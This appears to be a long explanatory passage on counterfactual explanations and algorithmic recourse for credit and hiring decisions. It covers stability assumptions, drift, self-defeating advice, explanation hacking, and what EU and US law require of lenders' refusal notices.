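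One student has an ability of 1, stress of 1 and sleep of −1, and didn't go to office hours. The score is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the student fails. "If you had gone to office hours, you would have passed" is true, because with everything else unchanged the score would have been exactly 1.

The student retakes the exam two weeks later. Ability will be the same, but stress and sleep probably won't. If they take new random values from the same bell curves, the second score after office hours averages 3 with a variance of 2, and the chance of passing is about 92%. (The paper prints 76%, because it counts ability once instead of twice. As it happens, 76% is this student's chance of passing the retake *without* office hours.)

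In practice nobody can look up a student's ability, so an adviser who knows only the first score has to allow for everyone who might have scored 0, from able students on a bad day to weaker students on a good one. The average ability of all these students is 0, so with office hours their second scores average 1, and half of them pass.

| What stays the same | Chance of passing with office hours | Chance without |
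|---|---|---|
| Ability, stress and sleep | 100% | 0% |
| Ability, which the adviser knows is 1 | 92% | 76% |
| Ability, but the adviser knows only the first score | 50% | 29% |

The last column helps in judging how much the office hours contributed. In the bottom row, more than half of the students who go to office hours and then pass would have passed the retake without going. A university that judged its advice only by how many of the students who took it passed would overstate the advice's effect.

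### What has to stay stable

Plečko and colleagues call their conditions for this kind of prediction *post-recourse stability*. They treat the two kinds of feature differently:

- For features that the action doesn't affect, the unobserved factors must stay exactly the same.
- For features that the action does affect, the person's lasting traits must stay the same. Passing circumstances may change, but their new values must come from the same distribution as the old ones.

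In the exam, ability is a lasting trait, and stress and sleep are temporary circumstances. The second condition fails if the retake comes in a bad week for everyone. Suppose average stress rises by 1 and average sleep falls by 1. Scores then drop by 2 points on average, which is more than office hours add, and the chance of passing in the bottom row drops from 50% to 14%. The condition can also fail in the student's favour, for example if people do better on a test because they have taken it before.

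When the conditions hold, an adviser can use ordinary records to predict the distribution of second scores. If everyone takes up the advice, the second scores of students who start going to office hours will have the same distribution as the first scores of students who went from the start. Without stability, and without records of people who have already acted on the advice, an adviser generally can't predict even this distribution.

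Ordinary records also can't show how far people keep their rank when a feature changes. If a student who did better than 70% of those who skipped office hours starts going, she might do better than 70% of those who go, or she might end up at any other rank. Plečko and colleagues describe this with a number τ, which is 1 if people keep their rank exactly and 0 if the first rank gives no information about the second. The two models of the financial course in the previous section differ only in that one preserves everyone's rank and the other reverses it. Finding τ requires records of the same people before and after the change.

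The researchers tried their method on real records of 10,459 applicants for credit secured on their homes. They took refused applicants who had often paid late and had used over half of their credit limit, and simulated a better payment record and a balance of 20% of the limit. They had to guess τ, so they tried values from 0.7 to 1. Lower values gave a wider spread of predicted results for an applicant, and the predicted chance of approval depended on the value chosen.

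Nobody in those records had acted on advice, so the researchers generated artificial applicants from equations fitted to the data. With 5,000 ordinary records and 500 before-and-after pairs, a statistical test could detect when the assumed link between the two ranks was wrong. In the last experiment, the researchers broke the stability conditions by making everyone's rank improve. Learning directly from before-and-after pairs then gave the most accurate predictions for 50 test applicants, and the method that assumed stability gave the least accurate.

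A lender that tracks the people who follow its advice could run the same test, but it would need to account for how those people may differ from those who don't. The methods can adjust for differences that appear in the lender's records, but the paper does not address the case in which unrecorded factors, such as determination, affect who follows the advice.

### Drift in features that were supposed to stay the same

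The first stability condition implies that features the action does not affect keep their old values. Virgolin studied what happens when these features change anyway, and compared this with setbacks in the features the person is trying to change.

A person can recover from a setback in a feature they are changing by continuing to work on it. If an applicant needs to reduce a debt to $2,500 and only gets it down to $3,000, the lender will refuse, because the smallest sufficient change leaves no margin, but the applicant can still pay off the other $500. When a feature that was supposed to stay the same changes, the person may have no way to reverse it. In Virgolin's example, inflation is one of the model's inputs, and a bank stops granting certain loans when inflation gets too high. An applicant who has saved exactly as much as the letter required may then be unable to get the loan.

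Virgolin tested this on five datasets, about credit risk, income, house prices, productivity at work and the risk that a prisoner reoffends. For each explanation, Virgolin changed the features by random amounts 100 times and checked whether the person could still reach the feature values the explanation specified, and how much change that would take. In the reoffending data, drift in the features that the explanation left unchanged often made those values impossible to reach. In the productivity data it never did, but only because the experiment allowed every feature to move in either direction.

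Even when recovery was possible, the total effort without any protection was typically 5 to 10 times what the person would have expected from the explanation. In the income data, it could exceed 100 times the expected effort, mostly because of setbacks in the features the person was changing.

To protect against setbacks, the search adds the largest likely setback to the effort each option requires, then chooses the option with the lowest total. To allow for shifts in the unchanged features, it tries 64 random variations of each candidate file and favours candidates that the model still approves. This second precaution was less reliable, making recovery more likely in the income, housing and reoffending data but not in the credit data. When nothing went wrong, advice with these protections required between one and seven times as much effort as ordinary advice. That was generally much less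 than the effort needed to repair unprotected advice.

With random forests, a kind of model that combines many decision trees, an ordinary search happened to find the protected answer in 54% of the housing cases and 27% of the credit cases, but in only 6% of the reoffending cases and none of the income cases. These figures depend on how much drift is realistic, which the researchers had to judge. They assumed, for instance, that savings might end up 10% above or below the intended amount. They also treated the features as independent, so a setback in one never affected another.

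Under the $225,000 loan rule, an applicant who reaches a salary of exactly $100,000 loses the loan if their balance falls by even a dollar. With a margin of $5,000, for a salary of $105,000, they still get the loan if their balance falls by $1,000. The same margin is enough if the lender raises its threshold to $230,000 and the balance stays the same, but not if both changes happen.

### Advice that defeats itself

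A threshold can move for reasons unrelated to the applicant, but the advice itself can also change the model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for a programming job. The model has learned that good candidates tend to have a master's degree in software engineering or to be active on GitHub, a website where programmers publish their code. A rejected applicant might therefore be told that a degree, or more activity on GitHub, would have been enough.

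A degree teaches the applicant something about software, but GitHub activity is easy to fake with tools that publish trivial changes every day. Suppose the company invites anyone whose profile gives at least a 50% chance of being a good programmer. Of 100 applicants with high activity, 80 are good, so the model accepts that profile. Then 100 rejected applicants, 10 of them good programmers, install such a tool. The profile now covers 200 people, of whom 90 are good, or 45%. When the company retrains its model on the new data, the model rejects everyone with that profile, including the people whose activity was genuine.

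If only one person had installed the tool, the retrained model would still have accepted the profile. So whether "more activity on GitHub will get you an interview" stays true depends on how many other people receive the same letter and act on it. This effect can't be detected by checking the explanation against the current model.

Researchers call an action *gaming* if it changes the model's prediction but not the real outcome the model is meant to predict. An action that changes the real outcome is *improvement*. Installing the tool is gaming, and learning to program better is improvement.

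König and colleagues call advice *performatively valid* if everyone who follows it and would then have been accepted by the old model is also accepted by the retrained one. This must hold whatever share of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice. The definition assumes that the retrained model is the best possible predictor for the new data and that the company keeps the same cut-off.

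### When the advice keeps working

Two applicants may have identical files, even though only one of them changed their file by following the company's advice. If knowing which one did so would help predict who is the better programmer, retraining can change the model's answer for that profile. If it wouldn't, the retrained model gives the same answer as before for every profile that the old model accepted, so the advice stays valid.

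König and colleagues then prove that, if no hidden factor affects several of the variables at once, this problem can arise in only two ways. Both involve an *effect* of the real outcome, such as GitHub activity, which good programmers tend to have because they are good. Either the company advises people to change an effect, or it uses an effect when making its decision or working out its advice. A company that avoids both can be sure its advice will remain valid.

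The second way is surprising because it means advice to get a degree can fail too. In the paper's example, qualification depends on the degree and on an unobserved trait, autonomy, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. People without a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.55, and people with one if it is above 0.45. People without a degree are active on GitHub if and only if they are qualified, while everyone with a degree is active.

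The model accepts people with a degree, because 55% of them are qualified. It rejects people with neither a degree nor any activity, who all have an autonomy of 0.55 or less. If they follow the advice and get a degree, only the 18% with an autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified. Once people who followed the advice make up one in five of those with the degree profile, the share who are qualified falls to 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 18%, or 47.6%, and the retrained model rejects everyone with that profile. (The paper's appendix gives 48.4%, which leads to the same decision.) By the same formula, about one in seven would be enough for the model to reject them all.

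The degree does help some of these people, so this isn't gaming. But the advice goes only to people whose low activity has already revealed their low autonomy, and their new files no longer show it. An adviser who used the degree's average result for all applicants would expect them to have a 55% chance of becoming qualified, while one who estimated the chance for this group alone would get 18% and could withhold the advice.

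König and colleagues prove that advice about causes is safe in two common situations. In the first, the unobserved influences take new values before the second decision. In their example, a patient in a closed psychiatric ward asks to spend a day outside, and the weather and the questions in a short examination differ from day to day. In the second, the influences stay the same, but the old and new files are equally informative about them, as when all the effects are linear and the unobserved influences are added on.

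### Three methods compared

The researchers compared three ways of choosing advice. An ordinary counterfactual explanation identifies the nearest file that the model accepts. The causal recourse of Karimi and colleagues identifies the action that leads to acceptance with the least effort. Improvement-focused recourse, from earlier work by König and others, identifies the action that is likely to make the person qualified with the least effort, so it changes only the causes of being qualified.

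The researchers used five artificial settings and one based on real data about first-year college grades. Each had one cause and one effect, and the unobserved influences stayed the same throughout. After applicants followed the advice, the researchers retrained the model on data in which a third of the cases came from these applicants. The table shows the change in the share of these applicants the model accepted, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

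| Setting | Counterfactual explanation | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, influences added | −94 | −93 | 0 |
| Linear, influences multiplied | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, influences added | −88 | −87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, influences multiplied | −1 | −16 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College grades | −81 | −81 | 0 |

The first two methods failed almost completely in five of the six settings. Both recommended changing the effect because the experiment made it easier to change than the cause. The results therefore show how badly such advice can fail when many people follow it, but not how often real advice recommends changing an effect. Changing an effect need not be disastrous, as the fourth row shows. The retrained model relied less on the effect there too, but it still accepted nearly everyone who had followed an ordinary counterfactual.

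Causal recourse did no better than the ordinary method, although it correctly predicts how one feature changes another. It is designed to change the model's decision, and the easiest way to do that was to change the effect.

### What it costs to make advice last

One remedy is to give advice with a margin, so that it still works after an ordinary model update. The method searches for the smallest change that would lead to approval under a randomly chosen new model with at least a given probability. This requires an assumption about which new models are possible. Applicants have to do more than necessary if the search covers models that nobody would deploy, and they get less protection than promised if it omits models that somebody might deploy.

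*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) tested three such methods, ROAR, TRexI and ElliCE, on 39 datasets in 7,020 runs. In most settings, the advice that survived updates best also moved people deepest into regions of the data full of approved cases. Those regions mostly reflect what the majority does. For instance, a self-taught programmer may have to get a formal degree because most successful applicants have one.

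This remedy requires more effort from applicants, and more from some than from others, but almost none from the institution. More durable advice tended to come with larger gaps between groups in the effort required, and the gaps looked worse still after the researchers allowed for how often each group was refused. It also tended to look less like the records of successful people from the applicant's own group. Some methods kept requiring more effort even when all of their advice already survived the update. The remedy also gives little protection against self-defeating advice, because even more GitHub activity is useless once the model no longer uses it.

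König and colleagues recommend the second remedy, advising people to change only causes of the real outcome. This can take the applicant far more effort, since earning a degree takes years, compared with minutes for a tool that fakes activity. Someone who can't change any of the causes gets no advice at all. The institution has to find out which features are causes, which its model doesn't show. To rule out failures like the one in the degree example, it might also have to stop using effects of the outcome in its decisions, which could make its predictions much less accurate. It may lose some accuracy in any case. König and colleagues cite work by Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven showing that predictions typically get worse once people receive such advice.

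Ganesh and colleagues propose instead that institutions share the burden. Several models can predict about equally well and still disagree about individual applicants. When the institution updates its system, it should train several such models and deploy the one that keeps the most past advice valid. If a randomly chosen new model would honour one person's advice with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independently chosen models would do so is

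1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 50%, the chance rises to 99.9% with ten models. The researchers write that people with middling chances gain most. They welcome this because approving a loan for someone who is very unlikely to repay it could do harm. But their formula supports the claim about who gains most only when there are few models. With 100 models, advice that would work under only 5% of models has a 99% chance of working under at least one.

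The formula applies to one person at a time, but the institution has to use the same model for everyone. If one applicant's advice works only under half of the models and another's works only under the other half, no single model suits both applicants. In their experiments, the researchers therefore picked the model under which the largest share of all the advice worked. Choosing among 10 models increased that share, and choosing among 100 increased it further, without making the advice more demanding. The gains were largest where a moderate share of the advice would have worked anyway, and small where almost none would have.

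The institution has to train and compare more models, which many developers already do when they tune a system, and keep a record of the advice it has given. The applicant doesn't need the extra margin, but the promise covers only this institution, because another lender or employer has no reason to choose its model in the same way. A degree may also be worth something to other employers.

Ganesh and colleagues leave open how their proposal would work when the advice changes the data. If enough applicants have faked their GitHub activity, every accurate model may give it no weight, and the company then can't choose an accurate model and still keep its promise to applicants who followed the advice.

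## Deciding whether the explanation can be offered as advice

A counterfactual explanation can be true of a lender's model and still mislead an applicant if the lender presents it as advice. The lender can calculate that its model would have approved the applicant with a higher income. It needs much more evidence to tell the applicant that a raise will secure the loan, because it is then predicting what will happen in the applicant's life and what it will do later as a lender.

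### Three statements a lender might make

Take the lender from an earlier section that adds income, in thousands of dollars, to twice the number of years in the current job and requires a total of at least 60. An applicant who earns $45,000 and has been in the job for six years scores 57. The lender could tell this applicant any of three things:

- "An income of $48,000 would have flipped our model's decision."
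- "If your employer raises your pay to $48,000, your file will show that income and at least six years in the job."
- "If you then reapply, we will approve you."

To check the statement about the model, the lender needs only the original file and the model that made the decision. It reruns the model with an income of 48 and six years in the job and gets exactly 60. This result doesn't depend on whether anyone would give the applicant a raise.

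To predict the applicant's new file, the lender has to know what the applicant will do and how long it will take. Barocas and colleagues use the same two features to show how "increase your income" can go wrong. Moving to a new job resets the years in the job to zero, as described earlier, while waiting for a raise adds to them. After one more year in the job, an income of $46,000 is enough to qualify. After eighteen months the applicant qualifies without a raise, so it would make little sense to work punishing hours during that time to earn one.

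Before promising approval, the lender also has to know that it will still be using this model and threshold, and that the applicant will pass any checks outside the model. The lender controls much of this, so it can commit to it instead of predicting it. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat each counterfactual explanation as a promise that an applicant who made the stated changes would get the loan, even if the model had changed since.

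Such a promise protects the applicant, but the lender has to say exactly what it covers. Someone who reaches $48,000 by changing jobs has met the stated income condition, although their score is now only 48. If the lender doesn't want to approve that person, it has to include the years in the job in its promise. It will probably want an end date too, since it may learn that some people approved under its old rule don't repay.

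### What a well-posed explanation has to state

*Counterfactuals Without Worlds* (2026) argues that many counterfactual explanations are "not false so much as under-specified". It says they leave out the range of alternatives under consideration, hold fixed features that depend on the changed one, and lose their connection to the person and the institution that have to use them. As a remedy, it proposes a "counterfactual contract" with six entries.

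Suppose the lender writes, "We have refused your application. If your income had been $48,000, you would have got the loan." The table shows the six entries for this letter, using invented details.

| Entry | Question it settles | This lender's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Which outcome, instead of which other? | Approval of $10,000 at 9% interest, instead of refusal |
| Modal space | Which alternatives count as possible? | Incomes of $48,000 or more, with six years in the job and the rest of the form unchanged |
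| Causal commitments | What else will the change affect? | A raise doesn't interrupt the years in the job; a new job resets them to zero |
| Admissible actions | How can the applicant get there? | A raise or longer hours with the same employer |
| Decision-rule stability | How long will the rule last? | The lender will keep this model and threshold until 30 June 2027 |
| Answerability relation | Who answers to whom, and for what? | The lender will honour these terms for this applicant, and a named credit officer handles disputes about the refusal |

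The contrast needs to include an interest rate because lenders set rates as well as approve or reject applications. Barocas and colleagues describe a careful borrower who would accept only a low-interest loan. If the lender explains how to qualify for a high-interest loan, this borrower may conclude that no other rate is available. The changes needed to qualify for the low-interest loan may also be quite different.

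"Incomes of $48,000 or more" is safe here because more income always raises the score. A model trained on data may not follow such a simple rule. It might give higher scores to people with two to four years in their job than to people with five or more, so an applicant advised to stay longer could stay past the range that helps. The lender can check for this by running the model on values beyond the target. It can also test values between the current one and the target, since some applicants will get only part of the way.

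The paper treats the six entries as separable, so getting one right doesn't ensure that the others are right. A lender that warns about changing jobs but then increases its threshold to 65 will still refuse an applicant who gets the raise promptly.

The statement about the model relies on the first two entries. Predicting the applicant's file also requires the causal commitments and the admissible actions, and promising approval further requires the stability of the rule. The answerability entry matters for all three, because someone who wants to dispute the refusal needs different help from someone who wants to reapply. Most readers would find a letter with all six entries hard to read, so the lender could keep the full table on file and print only what is likely to cause this applicant problems, which here is the warning about changing jobs.

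### The case for recourse

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, set out and then attack an ethical case for recourse made by Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020). People make plans that take years and contain smaller plans. Someone who wants to start a family may first want a house, which requires a mortgage. People can plan like this only if they know fairly reliably which actions will lead to which results. Since a refusal can upset the whole plan, they have a right to know how to get a different answer. On this view, recourse is valuable because it lets people reverse decisions "across a range of counterfactual scenarios", not just the one they received.

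A single counterfactual explanation doesn't meet that standard. The applicant above knows what to do if they stay with their employer, but the letter is no use if the employer goes bankrupt, because it doesn't show how the lender weighs income against years in the job. The argument therefore supports telling people much more than most explanations do.

*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) quotes a difficulty that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also raised for their own view. Disadvantaged people probably need recourse most often, and they may have the least time, energy, money and social connections to use it.

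### What the lender gets to choose

Barocas and colleagues doubt that lenders can give this kind of help. An explanation that names a few features assumes, among other things, that the credit decision can be separated from the rest of the applicant's life. Suppose a lender tells someone to stay longer in their current job when they are about to move to one with better health insurance. Staying would help with the loan, but they would give up the better insurance. A raise would improve much more than their credit, so seeking one may be better advice than a change that the search counts as smaller.

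A lender could give more suitable advice if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans, and it could collect much of this from social media. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because the lender would be invading people's privacy to respect their autonomy, and privacy is itself part of autonomy. People tell their lawyers such things without feeling that they have lost control of their lives, but a lawyer, unlike a lender, has to act in the client's interest.

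The applicant also lacks information. A woman who is told only to raise her income and reduce her debt may move to a better-paid job, unaware that the model also considers how long she has held her current one. Barocas and colleagues see this risk in any explanation that names only some of the features, because people change other things for their own reasons unless someone tells them not to.

Deciding what to leave out also gives the lender a new kind of power. It could base its explanation on the interest rate that suits the applicant or on the one that earns the lender the most, and the applicant could not tell which it had chosen. Barocas and colleagues point out that neither the law nor the technical proposals settle most of these choices.

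### The applicant who was too old

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh go further and argue that lenders should put understanding before recourse. In their main example, a bank refuses a loan to a 65-year-old. The applicant would have got the loan if they had been five to ten years younger. They would also have got it with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 a year more income. Age weighed most heavily in the decision, and the counterfactual about age is the nearest one. But nobody can become younger, so a method that looks for recourse discards that counterfactual, and the bank sends the applicant the one about debt and income.

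An invented example shows what the applicant doesn't find out. Suppose the bank deducts four points for each year of age above 55 and one point for every $5,000 of debt, and adds one point for every $2,000 of income. The applicant is 65, owes $150,000 and is 20 points short. Being 60 would add the missing 20 points. Having $50,000 less debt and earning $20,000 more would each add 10. Both of these changes are needed to make up the 20 points, so the explanation about debt and income is true and irreducible, and it would pass the tests in the earlier sections.

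The explanation is also bad advice, because it holds the applicant's age at 65 even though paying off $50,000 takes time. If the applicant needs two years to make both changes, they will be 67 and will have lost another 8 points. They will then need to pay off a further $40,000 or earn a further $16,000. Even one birthday is enough to make the advice fail, and an applicant who doesn't know that age counts can't anticipate this. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh make the related complaint that such explanations treat paying off $50,000 as something a person can do at once.

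Their main objection, though, is about responsibility. They compare the bank to a landlord whose building burned quickly because its materials broke the fire regulations. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept no furniture or books along the walls and had installed several fountain walls. The tenants could even do this in their next home. But offering this as the explanation would be absurd, since the landlord was at fault. Similarly, advice about debt makes the refusal look like the applicant's problem, while the explanation about age would give the applicant a reason to question the bank's rule, and possibly grounds for a legal challenge.

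Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call the underlying practice *explanation hacking*, after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. A complex model can have thousands of true counterfactuals for one decision. A bank can search through them until it finds one it likes without saying anything false, and the earlier work on cherry-picking found that outsiders have trouble detecting this. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want developers to "pre-register" their method and its assumptions, then keep to them even when the result is unwelcome. They also oppose tools that let people browse counterfactuals until they find one that suits them.

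Understanding the reason for a decision can also help with planning. An applicant who knows that age is the obstacle can stop saving to win this bank's approval and apply to another bank.

Much of this depends on whether a decision has a main reason. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh reply that several reasons can all be true while one matters most, but they don't offer a method for finding that one, and which one it is can depend on the comparison. Compared with a 55-year-old who has no debts, the applicant loses 40 points for age and 30 for debt, so age is the main reason. Compared with a 60-year-old who owes $25,000, the applicant loses 20 points for age and 25 for debt, so debt is the main reason. A bank that wanted to play down age could choose the second comparison. Pre-registration would help, because the bank would have to choose a comparison before it saw the result. Still, the applicant loses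 at least 20 points for age in both comparisons, so the argument against leaving age out doesn't depend on which reason is the main one.

### What defenders of recourse can answer

The bank can give both explanations, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept this. They don't object to advice as such, but they think every decision should come with an explanation of its central reasons, and that the bank should call anything else a recommendation. Once both sides agree to that, they mostly disagree about which of the two matters more when there is room for only one.

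The bank can also give several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommended. They suggested combining changes that belong together, such as a change of income with a change of career. The bank could tell the 65-year-old that being five years younger, owing $100,000 less, or earning $40,000 more would have been enough on its own.

These three figures also reveal most of the bank's rule. Anyone who has them can work out that a year of age counts as much as $20,000 of debt or $8,000 of income. Barocas and colleagues predict that firms won't adopt methods that expose their models like this. The risk is greatest for simple rules, since a model with hundreds of interacting features would take far more than three sentences to reconstruct.

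*Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) argues that a counterfactual explains a decision only together with a causal equation that supports it, which suggests that disclosure is an advantage. For this applicant, the useful part of the equation is that each year of age counts against them as much as $20,000 of debt. They could then work out that a two-year delay would count against them as much as $40,000 of debt.

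A lender can ask applicants what they are able to change. Budde and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which are features the person can't change at all, from soft ones, which are changes the person finds more or less difficult. For example, someone might easily raise their income, but by no more than 10%, and be able to raise their savings by 50% only with great effort. Before the search begins, people mark the features they can't change. They can also rank the others by difficulty or score each one. This partly addresses the worry about privacy, because an applicant can mark "income" as impossible to change without explaining why.

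Suppose the 65-year-old lives on a fixed pension and does that. The search can then change only debt, and it recommends $100,000 less of it. If the applicant can't manage that either, there is no advice to give. Budde and colleagues found the same problem in their experiments. Recommendations that respected hard constraints could be much less realistic and less likely to reverse the decision. Soft constraints weakened the recommendations less, but the method still recommended the changes that people least wanted to make.

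They also found that taking personal constraints into account can reveal differences between social groups in how much effort the recommendations take and how realistic they are. A lender that ignores these constraints might therefore think it treats two groups equally when one of them can't use its advice. Knowing that an applicant has no realistic option is still better than sending them a target they can't reach. The lender can then say so and explain why it refused them, which is the only useful thing it has left to offer.

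### What EU law requires

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) on what people can demand to know about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, had judged by automated means that she could not afford it. The information the firm later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court found that the firm had not explained its assessment properly. The city authority responsible for enforcing that decision thought the firm had done enough, so the woman went to court again.

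The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people in her position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The person must be able to understand which of their personal data the firm used. The main purpose is to let people give their side and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

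The judgment then comes close to describing a counterfactual explanation. For profiling of this kind, the Austrian court could find it sufficient for the firm to tell the woman how far a variation in her data would have changed the result. In its press release, the CJEU says this "could in particular be appropriate". Both wordings permit such an explanation but don't require it, and they leave the national court to decide whether it is clear enough in the case.

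The judgment doesn't discuss what has to stay the same while the data vary, but it arguably covers part of the problem. If a search changed two features and the firm reports only one, the firm has given a false account of how the result varies, which is hard to reconcile with explaining the procedure it "actually applied". The bank in the example of the 65-year-old would also seem to fall short if it mentioned only debt and income, because the applicant couldn't tell that it had used their age. But this reasoning supports only a duty to describe the past decision correctly. The CJEU was concerned with contesting decisions, and the judgment doesn't oblige a lender to warn people what they must not change before they reapply.

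The judgment also requires a firm that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the firm's interests against the person's in each case. Austria had a law that normally denied people access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the CJEU ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general exclusion.

### What US law requires

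The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which sets out the details, require American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. As Barocas and colleagues describe the rules, a lender has to state specific reasons, usually no more than four, and can't leave out any principal reason. In the example of the 65-year-old, a bank that named only debt and income would break this rule if age was a principal reason, even though its counterfactual was true.

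A principal reason can differ from the feature that a counterfactual changes. The official interpretation of Regulation B suggests comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or among all applicants. Suppose that, at the lender that requires 60 points, people who only just pass earn $40,000 and have ten years in their job on average. The applicant with $45,000 and six years is above that average on income and 8 points below it on years in the job. The principal reason is therefore length of employment, while the counterfactual changes income, and the applicant could learn something from both.

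Under the same interpretation, lenders "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". A lender can give "length of residence" as the reason without adding that the period was too short. Since the rule doesn't require lenders to state the direction of a change, let alone its size, it can't require them to list the features that must stay fixed.

Federal guidance on how this duty applies to AI has changed more than the duty itself. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, addressed complex algorithms in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022). Lenders could not use such algorithms if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added a warning about the agency's sample forms and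 repeated that the reasons must accurately describe the "factors actually considered or scored". The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as the law firm Morgan Lewis records in its *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*.

Withdrawing the circulars did not repeal the statute or the regulation they interpreted. The CFPB did amend Regulation B in 2026, and the new version took effect on 21 July, according to NASCUS's *CFPB Rule Summaries*. But Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) lists no change to the duty to state reasons. The changes it lists concern liability for practices that harm a protected group without any intent to discriminate, special credit programmes, and deadlines for small business lending.

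Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the CFPB issued a "Circular 2026-03" in May 2026, which makes lenders fully responsible for giving accurate reasons when they use machine learning. Its reported content is so close to that of Circular 2022-03 that the number may be a mistake, and a lender should find the document itself before relying on it. The practical difference is small, because Regulation B requires accurate reasons either way.

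Federal regulators are still paying attention to these refusals. In November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices (PYMNTS, *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). When a consumer report contributes to a refusal, the lender also has to name the company that supplied it, so the applicant knows whom to contact if the data are wrong.

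From 1 January 2027, Colorado will go further by requiring banks to disclose that they used AI in a decision, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The state has since adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection and set out when a company can decline a request for human review (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*).

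The 65-year-old would learn from a list of all the data that the bank used their age, and the woman thinking of changing jobs would learn that it used her years of employment. But neither would learn which entries a counterfactual explanation holds fixed. A bank that sends both the list and the explanation could fix that by adding one sentence: "The figures in this letter assume that everything else on the list stays the same."
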